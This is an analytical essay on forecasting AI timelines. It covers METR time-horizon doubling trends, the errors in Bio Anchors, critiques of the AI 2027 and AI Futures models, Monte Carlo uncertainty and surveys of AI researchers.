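Going from a 40-hour week to a 167-hour working month takes 2.1 doublings, or about 7 months at 3.6 months each. Reaching a 2,000-hour working year from the same start takes 5.6 doublings, or 20 months. A forecaster who thinks progress is speeding up might assume that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Then n doublings take 3.6 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1 months, and the 5.6 doublings to a working year take 16 months. The lower half of the table starts from 3 hours, for a forecaster who thinks AI is much weaker at ordinary work than at METR's tasks.

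| Start | Target | Doublings | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 167 hours | 2.1 | 7 months | 7 months | 8 months |
| 40 hours | 2,000 hours | 5.6 | 20 months | 16 months | 26 months |
| 3 hours | 167 hours | 5.8 | 21 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 hours | 2,000 hours | 9.4 | 34 months | 23 months | 52 months |

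The shape of the curve hardly matters for a target two doublings away, but for a target nine doublings away, the slowest case takes more than twice as long as the fastest. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the total never exceeds 36 months however many doublings there are, so the curve reaches every target within that time, even a thousand-year task. No real quantity can follow such a curve all the way, so the forecaster has to decide where it stops applying.

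The forecast can be wrong because the starting level was mismeasured, or because it assumes the wrong doubling time, the wrong curve shape, or the wrong level for the milestone. The next table changes one of these at a time and keeps the others as they are in the 20-month forecast.

| Unknown | Range | Months to the target | Would more benchmark results narrow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 2.3 times lower or higher than 40 hours | 16 to 25 | Yes |
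| Doubling time | 107 to 161 days | 20 to 30 | Yes |
| Shape of the curve | Each doubling 10% shorter or longer | 16 to 26 | Yes, but slowly |
| Level that matches the milestone | 167 to 20,000 hours | 7 to 32 | No |

The range for the doubling time is METR's 95% interval for the trend since 2023, as of January. Its central value was 131 days (about 4.3 months), longer than the current 3.6 months, so almost all of the range gives later dates than the current estimate does. An error in the starting level shifts every forecast date by the same number of months, while the effect of an error in the doubling time grows with lead time, as the effect of an error in the drift does for compute.

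More benchmark results would help us measure AI's current time horizon and its rate of growth more precisely, but they wouldn't tell us what time horizon a milestone requires. To learn what Automated Coder requires, for example, we would have to observe how well a company does when AIs with a known time horizon do the work. Young's hidden coin is a similar case, since readings from the wrong place don't reduce the forecaster's uncertainty, however many there are. The AI Futures Model, a timeline model, relies on an assumed requirement, as does any forecast made by drawing a line on METR's chart and marking a milestone on it.

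### How well is the starting point known?

The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which spans 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the current pace. The newsletter Understanding AI noted that METR staff had urged people not to take the estimate too literally.

The interval is wide because the AIs had nearly saturated the benchmark. Once an AI solves most of the longest tasks, its 50% point lies near or beyond the end of the data, and METR has to infer it from the slope of the fitted curve. Only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, and in May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Adding longer tasks does narrow the interval. When METR increased the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

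But the fix gets more expensive as AIs become more capable. Of those 31 long tasks, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. Four human attempts at a 167-hour task would take 668 hours of paid work, and a set of 30 such tasks would take about 20,000 hours, or ten working years. At the current pace, doubling the length of the longest tasks would keep them ahead of the AIs for less than four more months. This kind of measurement error is reducible in principle, but to reduce it, evaluators have to add longer tasks and time people on them before the AIs catch up.

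Errors in METR's estimates of human task times affect the doubling time less than the level of the time horizons. If METR had overestimated every human time by the same factor, every time horizon would be too long by that factor, but the slope of the trend line would be unchanged. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Counting failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger engineers, which might bias the trend itself. If it did, those tasks would look too short, and true progress would be faster than the line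 suggests.

The choice of tasks matters more. METR's January revision added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, making the trend steeper. METR thinks it probably drew the new tasks from a slightly different range of difficulty. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses an unrelated benchmark, finds a similar doubling time of 4.8 months but puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 38 hours, three times METR's figure. Forecasters can therefore have more confidence in how fast the time horizon grows than in what it is today.

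### The change of trend around 2024

METR's original paper, by Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and others (2025), found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that the trend might have accelerated in 2024. The January figures support this. The doubling time was 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024, although METR published the last figure without a confidence interval.

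The most likely cause of the acceleration is reasoning models, which companies began releasing in late 2024. They train these models by reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for successful answers) to work through a problem at length before answering, which takes much more computation per answer. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures of ability at about the time the first reasoning models came out. Its evidence comes mostly from programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and training can reward it. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

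Because of the change, a forecast based on the older trend would have been far too low. Starting from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes in March 2023, a seven-month doubling time gives about 3.7 hours in September 2026, roughly a tenth of a working week. A 131-day doubling time gives about 50 hours, which is close to what happened, but nobody could have estimated that doubling time in 2023. More data from before the change would have made a forecaster more confident in the wrong forecast.

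Whether the faster trend lasts depends partly on why it started. *METR Time Horizons*, a post that puts the new pace at about tenfold a year, treats it as a temporary boost. Companies at first spent little of their compute on reinforcement learning and could increase that share quickly. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the total, its compute can only grow as fast as the total does, so the post forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The argument is reasonable, but METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months is almost exactly tenfold a year, so the slowdown has not yet shown up.

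### A straight line or a bend?

On METR's logarithmic chart, a constant doubling time makes a straight line. The best reason to extend that line is that the exponential trend has held up against the alternatives. METR compared linear, exponential and hyperbolic curves for models released from 2019 to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. METR also rejects a logistic curve, which levels off, because growth has shown no sign of slowing. The early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data would produce very different ceilings. The trend has since continued on the longer tasks of the November update. A forecaster can also extend the line without knowing what causes the trend, which helps when the causes are in dispute. However, Cotra mostly followed the line in January, and within two months she found her forecast for the end of 2026 too low.

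The case for an upward bend in the trend is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed, though *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If faster progress produces better AI researchers, which produce still faster progress, each doubling should take less time than the last. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates that a naive extrapolation of this compounding leads to superintelligence within a year. Time horizons do not yet show such a bend. Going from 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to a working week by September 2026 takes 2.9 doublings in about ten months, or 3.4 months each, which is no faster than METR's estimated doubling time of 89 days since 2024. But the intervals are so wide that they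 could easily hide a moderate bend.

A downward bend could come from the limits on compute, as in the model of Whitfill and colleagues.

The time-horizon trend might also speed up or slow down because of how difficulty changes with task length. Nguyen and Fithian assumed only that a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans, not that it rises linearly with the logarithm of that time. They found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their fits predicted held-out data better than METR's in all 12 of their tests. The steady trend still holds, because METR's published estimates closely track the AI's underlying ability in Nguyen and Fithian's model. But the relationship beyond about 30 hours is unknown. The time horizon will jump once AIs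 reach a month if year-long projects are barely harder for them than month-long ones, but it will stall if long projects require some ability that short ones don't.

Another year of data may not show whether the doubling time is constant, shrinking or growing. Starting from 40 hours, the time horizon after 12 months would be about 400 hours with a constant doubling time, 580 hours if each doubling took 10% less time than the last, and 320 hours if each took 10% more. The highest of these is only 1.8 times the lowest, and the uncertainty interval for a single recent model's time horizon has been wider than that. After two years, the same three assumptions give about 4,000, 55,000 and 1,600 hours, which are different enough to distinguish. More data therefore reduces this kind of structural uncertainty slowly at first and then quickly.

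### Scores that jump

METR's tasks range in length from seconds to days, so results rise gradually as ability improves. Scores on other benchmarks can stay near zero and then jump. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched its reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, but the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

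No trend line fitted in March could have predicted this jump, because a score near zero doesn't show whether an AI is just short of solving the problems or nowhere near. Going from 1% to 70.3% multiplied the odds of success by more than 230. On a test where each doubling of the time horizon doubles the odds, that would take almost eight doublings, or 28 months at METR's current rate, but it took eight months. Either AI improved much faster at these puzzles than at software tasks, or the puzzles are so similar in difficulty that an AI that can solve one can soon solve most of them. The thirty-point difference between the two setups also shows that a score depends on the tools around the model.

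A time horizon can jump too. Researchers used data from 2019 to April 2026 to estimate how long a task AI can do without writing out its reasoning, and their median forecast was 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put that model's figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The full range was 8 minutes to an hour because the model had almost saturated their tasks, but even the lower end exceeds the forecast for 2028. A forecast can be well supported by all the data available before a jump and still be wrong by years.

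### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In most jobs, by contrast, workers know the project and their colleagues, and often nobody can say exactly what counts as success. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, not to what someone who already knows the project could do. It found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check, and it expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

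The November update measured part of this gap. In one task, AIs designed new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AIs also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The gap may persist, because reinforcement learning is hard to apply when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

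Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap between benchmark results and real work. Naam converts models' scores on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks into METR-style time horizons and compares them with the lengths of real tasks that AI completes inside Google and OpenAI. The OpenAI figures come from *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how AI agents affect the company's own research. For the same models at an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based figures are 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's central estimate works out at about 12 minutes. At the current doubling time, a forecaster who ignored a 33-fold gap would place the milestone 18 months too early.

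The gap may be smaller than it looks, because some of the companies' tasks could be impossible for anybody, an objection that Naam lists. On the earlier curve, each doubling of task length halves the odds of success. If 10% of tasks are impossible, an AI must succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, which halves its 80% time horizon. If just over 19% are impossible, that horizon falls 33-fold, and at 20% it no longer exists. The 50% time horizon would fall only about 1.6-fold in the 19% case, so comparing the companies' results with the benchmarks at 50% would be a good test of this explanation.

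Impossible tasks can't explain Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies. A fixed share of impossible tasks lowers the time horizon without changing its growth rate. But four months is only about one doubling, so the evidence is weak. If the slower growth continues, the level on METR's scale that matches a real-world milestone will keep rising, and extrapolating the benchmark will produce increasingly premature dates. However, METR found that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic while the models still lacked judgment, so companies may be able to automate a great deal by giving AI the well-defined work and leaving the judgment to people.

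## How do timeline models represent what they do not know?

A forecaster can turn a benchmark trend into a date only after deciding what score the milestone requires. Timeline models make that requirement explicit and combine it with estimates of how compute and algorithms will grow to calculate when it will be met. Most also give a probability range. The usefulness of that range depends on which inputs the modellers allowed to vary, because an input fixed at one value adds nothing to the range, however doubtful the value is.

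### Bio Anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report set the pattern for later timeline models. It estimated how many operations it would take to train an AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. GPT-3, the most advanced AI at the time, had taken about 10²³. Since nobody could measure the requirement directly, Cotra made five guesses from biology. One started from the computing a human brain does, and another, at 10⁴⁵ operations, from all animal brains in evolutionary history. She weighted the guesses, projected the growth of effective compute, and arrived at a median of about 2050. In 2022 she revised the median to 2040.

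In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, looked for the error in Cotra's forecast. He relied on a report card by John Crox, which compared the growth rates in Cotra's report and in a later model by Tom Davidson with Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6× a year, but it grew 10.7×. They put algorithmic progress at about 1.3× a year, while Epoch AI put it at 3×. The rest of the gap came from actual training compute, which grew about 3.6× a year, while their figures imply 2.8×.

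The number of years needed to close a gap in effective compute is the logarithm of the gap divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Alexander estimates the gap at about twelve orders of magnitude, or a trillionfold.

| Growth rates used | Effective compute per year | Years to grow a trillionfold |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's and Davidson's | 3.6× | 22 |
| Only training compute corrected | 4.7× | 18 |
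| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3× | 13 |
| Both corrected | 10.7× | 12 |

This calculation is cruder than Cotra's, which used a whole distribution of requirements. It shows that the error was mostly in algorithmic progress, since correcting that alone removes nine of the ten years.

Critics at the time mostly attacked the biological guesses, which mattered less than they seemed to because a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by only 1.8 years if growth is 3.6× a year. The highest and lowest guesses also roughly cancelled out. According to Astral Codex Ten, using only the most plausible guess, a human brain that plans hours to days ahead, would hardly have changed the result.

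Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had spent the least time on. Her main source, a study of six image-recognition models, found that the computation needed to match a 2012 model had halved about every 16 months, or improved 1.7× a year. A colleague's reading of older work on other problems suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months, or 1.3× to 1.9× a year. Cotra chose a figure at the slow end, arguing that researchers make faster progress on narrow, well-defined tests than they would on general ability. Later research found that the speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Image recognition was an easy task by then, with most of the gains already made.

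Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organisation, criticised Cotra's model for treating the halving time of compute prices and algorithmic efficiency as fixed numbers instead of distributions, which made it overconfident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median. Hobbhahn was right, but a distribution would have helped only if it had been wide enough. The range Cotra knew of for algorithmic progress, 1.3× to 1.9×, did not include the true rate, and using it would have given 17 to 22 years instead of 22.

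Most of the error was reducible in 2020. About four of the ten years came from choosing 1.3× over the 1.7× in the main source, which Cotra could have avoided with the evidence she already had. Another five came from the difference between 1.7× and 3×. Repeating the image-recognition study on language models could have narrowed that gap, although the record was short and the rate might have changed afterwards. The last year or so came from training compute, mostly because companies later chose to train their models for longer, a decision researchers could not have measured in 2020.

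Other critics doubted the structure of the model. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant, which has not happened so far. He also argued that AGI would come sooner than Cotra thought, because either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better. The first of these now looks right. The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that a complicated-looking model could depend on one or two rough guesses. He was thinking mainly of Moore's law and mentioned algorithmic progress almost in passing.

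### Letting AI speed up the research

Bio Anchors assumed that algorithms would improve at a steady rate regardless of what AI could do. Davidson's 2023 model dropped that assumption. It divides AI software and hardware research into many tasks and estimates how much more effective compute it takes to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. As AIs take over more tasks, research gets more input and effective compute grows faster. Epoch AI's GATE model works similarly.

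Davidson's model and GATE both set the requirement for AGI as Bio Anchors did, so they share its uncertainty about that requirement. Including automation in Davidson's model moved the median forecast about ten years earlier, to the early 2040s. When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into that model without changing its equations, the forecast moved to 2030. GATE gives 2034 at its median settings. Here the inputs mattered at least as much as the new structure, which is somewhat reassuring because better inputs are easier to find than a better structure.

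### AI 2027's model and its critics

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, came with a timeline model. The model forecast when AI companies would develop a superhuman coder, an AI that can do the work of a company's best programmers 30 times as fast and in many copies. The simpler of its two methods extended METR's time-horizon trend, starting from 15 minutes at an 80% success rate with a doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters gave about equal weight to a constant doubling time and one that shrank by 10% with each doubling.

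Eli Lifland chose ten years of work as the time horizon a superhuman coder would need, while another forecaster chose six weeks. Without accounting for AI speeding up research, the two curves give the following waits.

| Required time horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

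An eightyfold disagreement about the requirement shifts the forecast date by 28 months on the first curve but only 8 months on the second. The choice of curve therefore hid much of the forecasters' uncertainty.

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous physicist titotal, showed that the curve with shrinking doubling times reaches infinity after 45 months (4.5 divided by 0.1) whatever the starting time horizon. When a Reddit user changed the starting time horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035. titotal accepted that such a curve might be a fair approximation for a short period but found the evidence for it weak. One argument for the curve was that companies now release models sooner after training them, but titotal pointed out that this would make recent growth look faster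 than it was, which supports a slower trend.

titotal also objected that the model drew most of its inputs from distributions but fixed the starting time horizon and the 10% shrinkage at single values. The shrinkage was among the inputs that affected the date most. Hobbhahn had found the same fault in Bio Anchors.

Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before publication, agreed with parts of it and withdrew the argument about release dates. He disagreed with titotal about method. A revised version of the model in June 2025 met some of the objections, though titotal thought most still applied. The AI Futures Project still defends an upward bend, arguing that AIs will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length, so the time horizon must at some point go to infinity. That is a fair argument for a bend, but it doesn't establish when the bend begins.

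### How the AI Futures Model works

The replacement, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), is a single model that runs from today's AI to superintelligence in three stages.

The first stage ends at the Automated Coder milestone. The original version extended METR's trend to a time horizon the forecaster considered sufficient for that milestone and converted the horizon into a level of effective compute. It then calculated when the leading company would reach that level, allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, AI's help with research, and time-horizon doublings that get easier.

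In the second stage, AIs acquire research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and selecting and interpreting experiments. This stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher. In the third stage, AIs improve themselves without human researchers. Some simulations reach superintelligence within months, while in others self-improvement stalls until more compute is available.

Three equations connect the stages:

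research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × research effort

effective compute = training compute × S

Here S is software efficiency, meaning how much ability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, and β (beta) measures how quickly further gains become harder to find. Dividing the second equation by S gives the growth rate of software efficiency, which is research effort divided by S^β. If S doubles, research effort must rise by a factor of 2^β to keep the growth rate constant.

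The main disagreement between Kokotajlo and Erdil depends on terms in these equations. Suppose that each doubling of effective compute doubles the AIs' research taste m times. Then a doubling of S multiplies research effort by 2^m and difficulty by 2^β. If m is greater than β, each doubling comes faster than the last, even with no more chips. In December, Lifland's settings produced this feedback loop in 38% of simulations. In the median case, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before. Nobody has observed AIs running a whole research programme, so estimates of m are based on how quickly AIs have moved through the human range on other skills.

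### What a Monte Carlo simulation does

The model uses Monte Carlo simulation to turn uncertain inputs into a range of dates. It draws a value for every input from that input's distribution, calculates one future, records the dates, and repeats this many times. The forecast's percentiles come from these recorded dates.

A simple model that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026 makes the procedure easy to follow. It assumes that coding uplift minus one grows exponentially, so that an uplift of 1, which means no help at all, counts as zero. The wait is then

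months = D × log₂((U* − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

where U₀ is today's uplift, U* is the uplift at Automated Coder and D is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's median values were 2×, 20× and 5 months. This makes 4.2 doublings and 21 months, so Lifland and colleagues reported an arrival date of May 2028. Keeping U* at 20× and trying three values for each of the other inputs gives nine futures. The values for today's uplift roughly span the gap between METR's study and Anthropic's staff survey, and the seven-month doubling time is an illustration.

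| Doubling time | Uplift today 1.2× | Uplift today 2× | Uplift today 4× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 23 months | 15 months | 9 months |
| 5 months | 33 months | 21 months | 13 months |
| 7 months | 46 months | 30 months | 19 months |

If all nine cases are equally likely, the median is 21 months but the average is 23, because the slow cases are further from the middle than the fast ones. A Monte Carlo simulation works the same way, but with thousands of draws from smooth distributions. A better measurement of today's uplift would remove whole columns, which shows how much of the range is reducible.

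The range from a full model is harder to interpret. AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of its model's inputs rest on data and the others are intuitive guesses. The range also combines uncertainty about present facts, such as the current doubling time, with uncertainty about decisions companies have not yet made, such as how much compute they will buy in 2030, so readers can't tell from the percentiles how much the range would narrow with better measurements.

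Modellers can handle some structural uncertainty by turning it into parameter uncertainty. An input in the AI Futures Model controls whether successive doublings get easier or harder, so each simulation can follow a different curve. Kokotajlo found that switching to a constant doubling time made his date for Automated Coder five years later, 2034. With a constant doubling time of about four months, the date was 2030. The method covers only the curves that modellers think to include, and they must still guess how likely each one is.

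Modelers can also correlate the draws. The AI Futures Project linked the speed at which AIs improve at coding to the speed at which they improve at research taste, reasoning that fast progress in one would probably come with fast progress in the other. If the two were drawn independently, a slow value of one would offset a fast value of the other in many simulations, making the forecast range too narrow.

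In December 2025, Lifland's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for the arrival of Automated Coder were 2027.5, 2032.5 and 2085. The late tail extends far past the period the data cover. As a rule of thumb, AI Futures Project suggests expecting a trend to last about as long as it already has, which takes METR's trend into the early 2030s. Farmer and Lafond's formula supports similar caution. The project still runs its simulations into the 2050s and beyond, and accepts that they are more likely to diverge from reality the further they go.

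### A redesign that moved the date by years

With Lifland's median inputs, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if doublings got faster and in September 2028 if they did not. The new model predicted December 2031. The AI Futures Project described this as a shift of three to five years and attributed the five-year shift to the following changes.

| Change | Approximate delay |
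|---|---|
| Updated inputs, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |
| Less speed-up from AIs short of a superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Counting the compute that experiments need | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 of the years in the first row came from time horizons growing more slowly than expected. Most of the rest came from the modellers changing their minds about how to model the same world.

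Part of the second row was a mistake. The old model assumed that if AIs permanently doubled researchers' productivity, software efficiency would permanently grow twice as fast, as if β were zero. When β is above zero, the extra growth raises S, further gains become harder to find, and the speed-up fades. The old model also had a bug in how it filled in the years between present AIs and a superhuman coder.

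None of the old model's ranges could have accounted for this shift, because every simulation contained the same mistakes. The new model assigned only a 9% chance to a date before the old model's median. Kokotajlo, who used different inputs, reported a smaller shift, from 2027 to 2029, in a reply on the AI Futures Project blog.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved both forecasters' medians for Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier.

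| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

New data on time horizons explain much of the April change. Both forecasters shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon required for Automated Coder from three years to one, based on his impression of Claude Opus 4.6 rather than a measurement. At four months per doubling, that cut moves his forecast about six months earlier.

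### Corrections by hand

The forecasters adjust the model's output before publishing their forecasts. In December, Lifland's settings gave a median of late 2030, which he moved to mid-2032 because he expected the model to contain errors he hadn't found and thought a shortage of training data might slow progress. He also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo kept his median but widened the range in both directions. Brendan Halstead, who joined them for the August forecast, thought the model was too confident about when Automated Coder would arrive. He reduced the chance of it arriving by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

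It is hard to derive a correction for unknown errors from data, but past errors offer some guidance. Lifland made a similar correction to the AI 2027 model, moving its median from December 2028 to 2030, and by the end of 2025 he thought the later date looked better. The modellers have since found another omission that made the forecast too fast. Until August 2026, the model left out the time companies need to train a new AI model with software improvements before they can use them.

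Such errors would tend to make forecasts too early, because a modeller who leaves out a step in the research process usually leaves out a delay. But Bio Anchors forecast a date that was decades too late, and the AI Futures Project found in November 2026 that AI was speeding up research sooner than it had expected. Astral Codex Ten points out that a forecast's fallibility is no reason to expect a later date. Kokotajlo's correction, which extends the range in both directions, fits this record better than one that only adds years.

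### Do three agreeing methods justify more confidence?

By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues no longer trusted time horizons enough to rely on them alone. They didn't know which time horizon corresponds to Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, so they added two other ways of setting the effective compute that the milestone requires.

One new anchor is coding uplift. The forecaster supplies today's uplift and its doubling time, which determine how AI and human labour combine in the model. The model then calculates the level of effective compute at which Automated Coder arrives. The other new anchor, revenue, uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The leading company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the forecaster guesses how much revenue a company would have when it reaches Automated Coder. Each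 forecaster combines the three anchors into one distribution, giving uplift the most weight.

All three anchors gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date. He had guessed the inputs without calculating the results, and he took the agreement as a reason to be somewhat more confident. He added a fourth method, which compares real progress with the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the pace was about 65% of the scenario's, and they later revised this to about 75%. At that pace, Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

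The agreement among the three methods is weaker evidence if their errors are correlated. Suppose each method's error has a standard deviation of σ, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ (rho), where 0 means uncorrelated and 1 means perfectly correlated. The error of the three methods' average then has a variance of σ²(1 + 2ρ)/3. If σ is two years and the errors are uncorrelated, averaging reduces the standard deviation to 1.2 years. If ρ is 0.8, it only falls to 1.9 years, which is little better than a single method.

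The errors in the three anchors are probably related, because all three go into the same model, with the same projections of compute and the same equations for automated research. One person guesses both the required time horizon and the required revenue, and someone who feels that Automated Coder is close will tend to guess low for both. Lifland and colleagues say that they tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but they accept that their existing views may have influenced them, and Lifland did see results from the simple uplift model before choosing his uplift values. The comparison with AI 2027 draws on the same kinds of data. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that uplift was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, and that the 65% figure mainly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. One of the scenario's writers replied that revenue had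 since passed the prediction.

All the anchors also depend on data from the last two years or so. If the boost from reinforcement learning is temporary, growth in time horizon, uplift and revenue may all slow together.

Using the same three anchors, the forecasters arrived at medians spread over more than two years. Some of this spread comes from their manual corrections, but it suggests that the choice of forecaster affects the date more than the choice of method does.

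The agreement between the methods has some value because METR's tasks, staff surveys and company accounts have different faults. If revenue leads to the same early date as METR's tasks, for example, a fault in the tasks can't be the only reason for that date. Agreement therefore reduces uncertainty about measurements of the present. It does little to reduce uncertainty about the equations the methods share or about whether current trends will last, and these two uncertainties account for most of the late tail.

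### When the model meets a surprise

METR's November estimate soon tested this confidence by implying an acceleration that the model had assigned less than a 4% chance. Lifland and colleagues responded by discarding every simulated future that didn't match the new estimate and looking at when the rest reached a Superhuman AI Researcher. They also tried several simpler extrapolations.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
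|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match a 1.7× acceleration | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extension of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| A simple model by Davidson, if software-only growth takes off | Some time in 2027 |
| Uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

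Filtering is a sound way to learn from evidence if the simulations include the right future. When fewer than one simulation in 25 passes the filter, the new median depends on rare combinations of inputs, where the original guesses had the least support. The result is also sensitive to the exact filter. For example, adding the condition that the acceleration was 1.2× in May made the dates later.

Another reading is that the model's structure is wrong. Suppose that before November a forecaster gave the model an 80% chance of being roughly right, and put the chance of an acceleration this large at 4% if it was right and 20% if it was wrong. By Bayes' rule, the model's chance of being right should fall to about 44% (0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032, against 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). Filtering treats the model as certain to be right. The forecasters didn't rely on the filtered model alone, and they said that METR's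 report was the biggest influence on their views. That also matters for the agreement in the table, because most of the methods in it use either METR's findings or Anthropic's own data.

Others drew weaker conclusions from the same evidence. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little under 50% and thinks many people were catching up on evidence they should have acted on months before. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that AI may have caused less of the acceleration than METR supposed. Companies have good reason to give researchers more compute for experiments when those researchers become more productive. If Anthropic had raised its experiment compute to twice the trend level, that alone would have sped up progress about 1.24×, according to a model Tadepalli borrows from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. On a logarithmic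 scale, that would account for nearly a third of a doubling in pace, leaving at most 1.6× for AI, a little under the figure used for the filter. Anthropic has records of how it divided its compute, so this is one of the easier uncertainties to resolve.

Tadepalli's other objection concerns the last part of the model, the step from automated AI research to an AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. METR studied the automation of AI research, but this later step may depend on gathering data in fields that have little to do with it. Somebody who expects the step to take a decade has no reason to change their mind because of METR's report. The AI Futures Project already described its translation from research ability to general ability as very rough, and a filter based on research speed can't improve it.

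## What do expert surveys show, and how much of the spread is disagreement?

The AI Futures Model uses several inputs that nobody has measured, so its three forecasters had to guess them. Surveys ask hundreds or thousands of specialists, so one person's blind spot matters less. But a survey respondent gives each question far less thought than a modeller does, and a small change in wording can move the combined answer by decades. Survey dates are uncertain partly because analysts may not know what the experts really believe, which better questions could reveal. They are also uncertain because the experts are unsure about AI and disagree with each other, which better questions can measure but not remove.

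### Two versions of full automation

In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI venues. The 2,778 replies made this the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the answers about two milestones, each put to a separate random group. The first, "high-level machine intelligence", arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second, "full automation of labor", arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey asked both groups to consider what is feasible, whether or not anybody adopts it, and to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury.

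Each respondent gave three points on a curve of probability against time. The researchers fitted a gamma distribution, a common curve for waiting times, to each person's points and then averaged the curves. In the 2023 survey, the averaged curve reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. Earlier editions show a similar gap.

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
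|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

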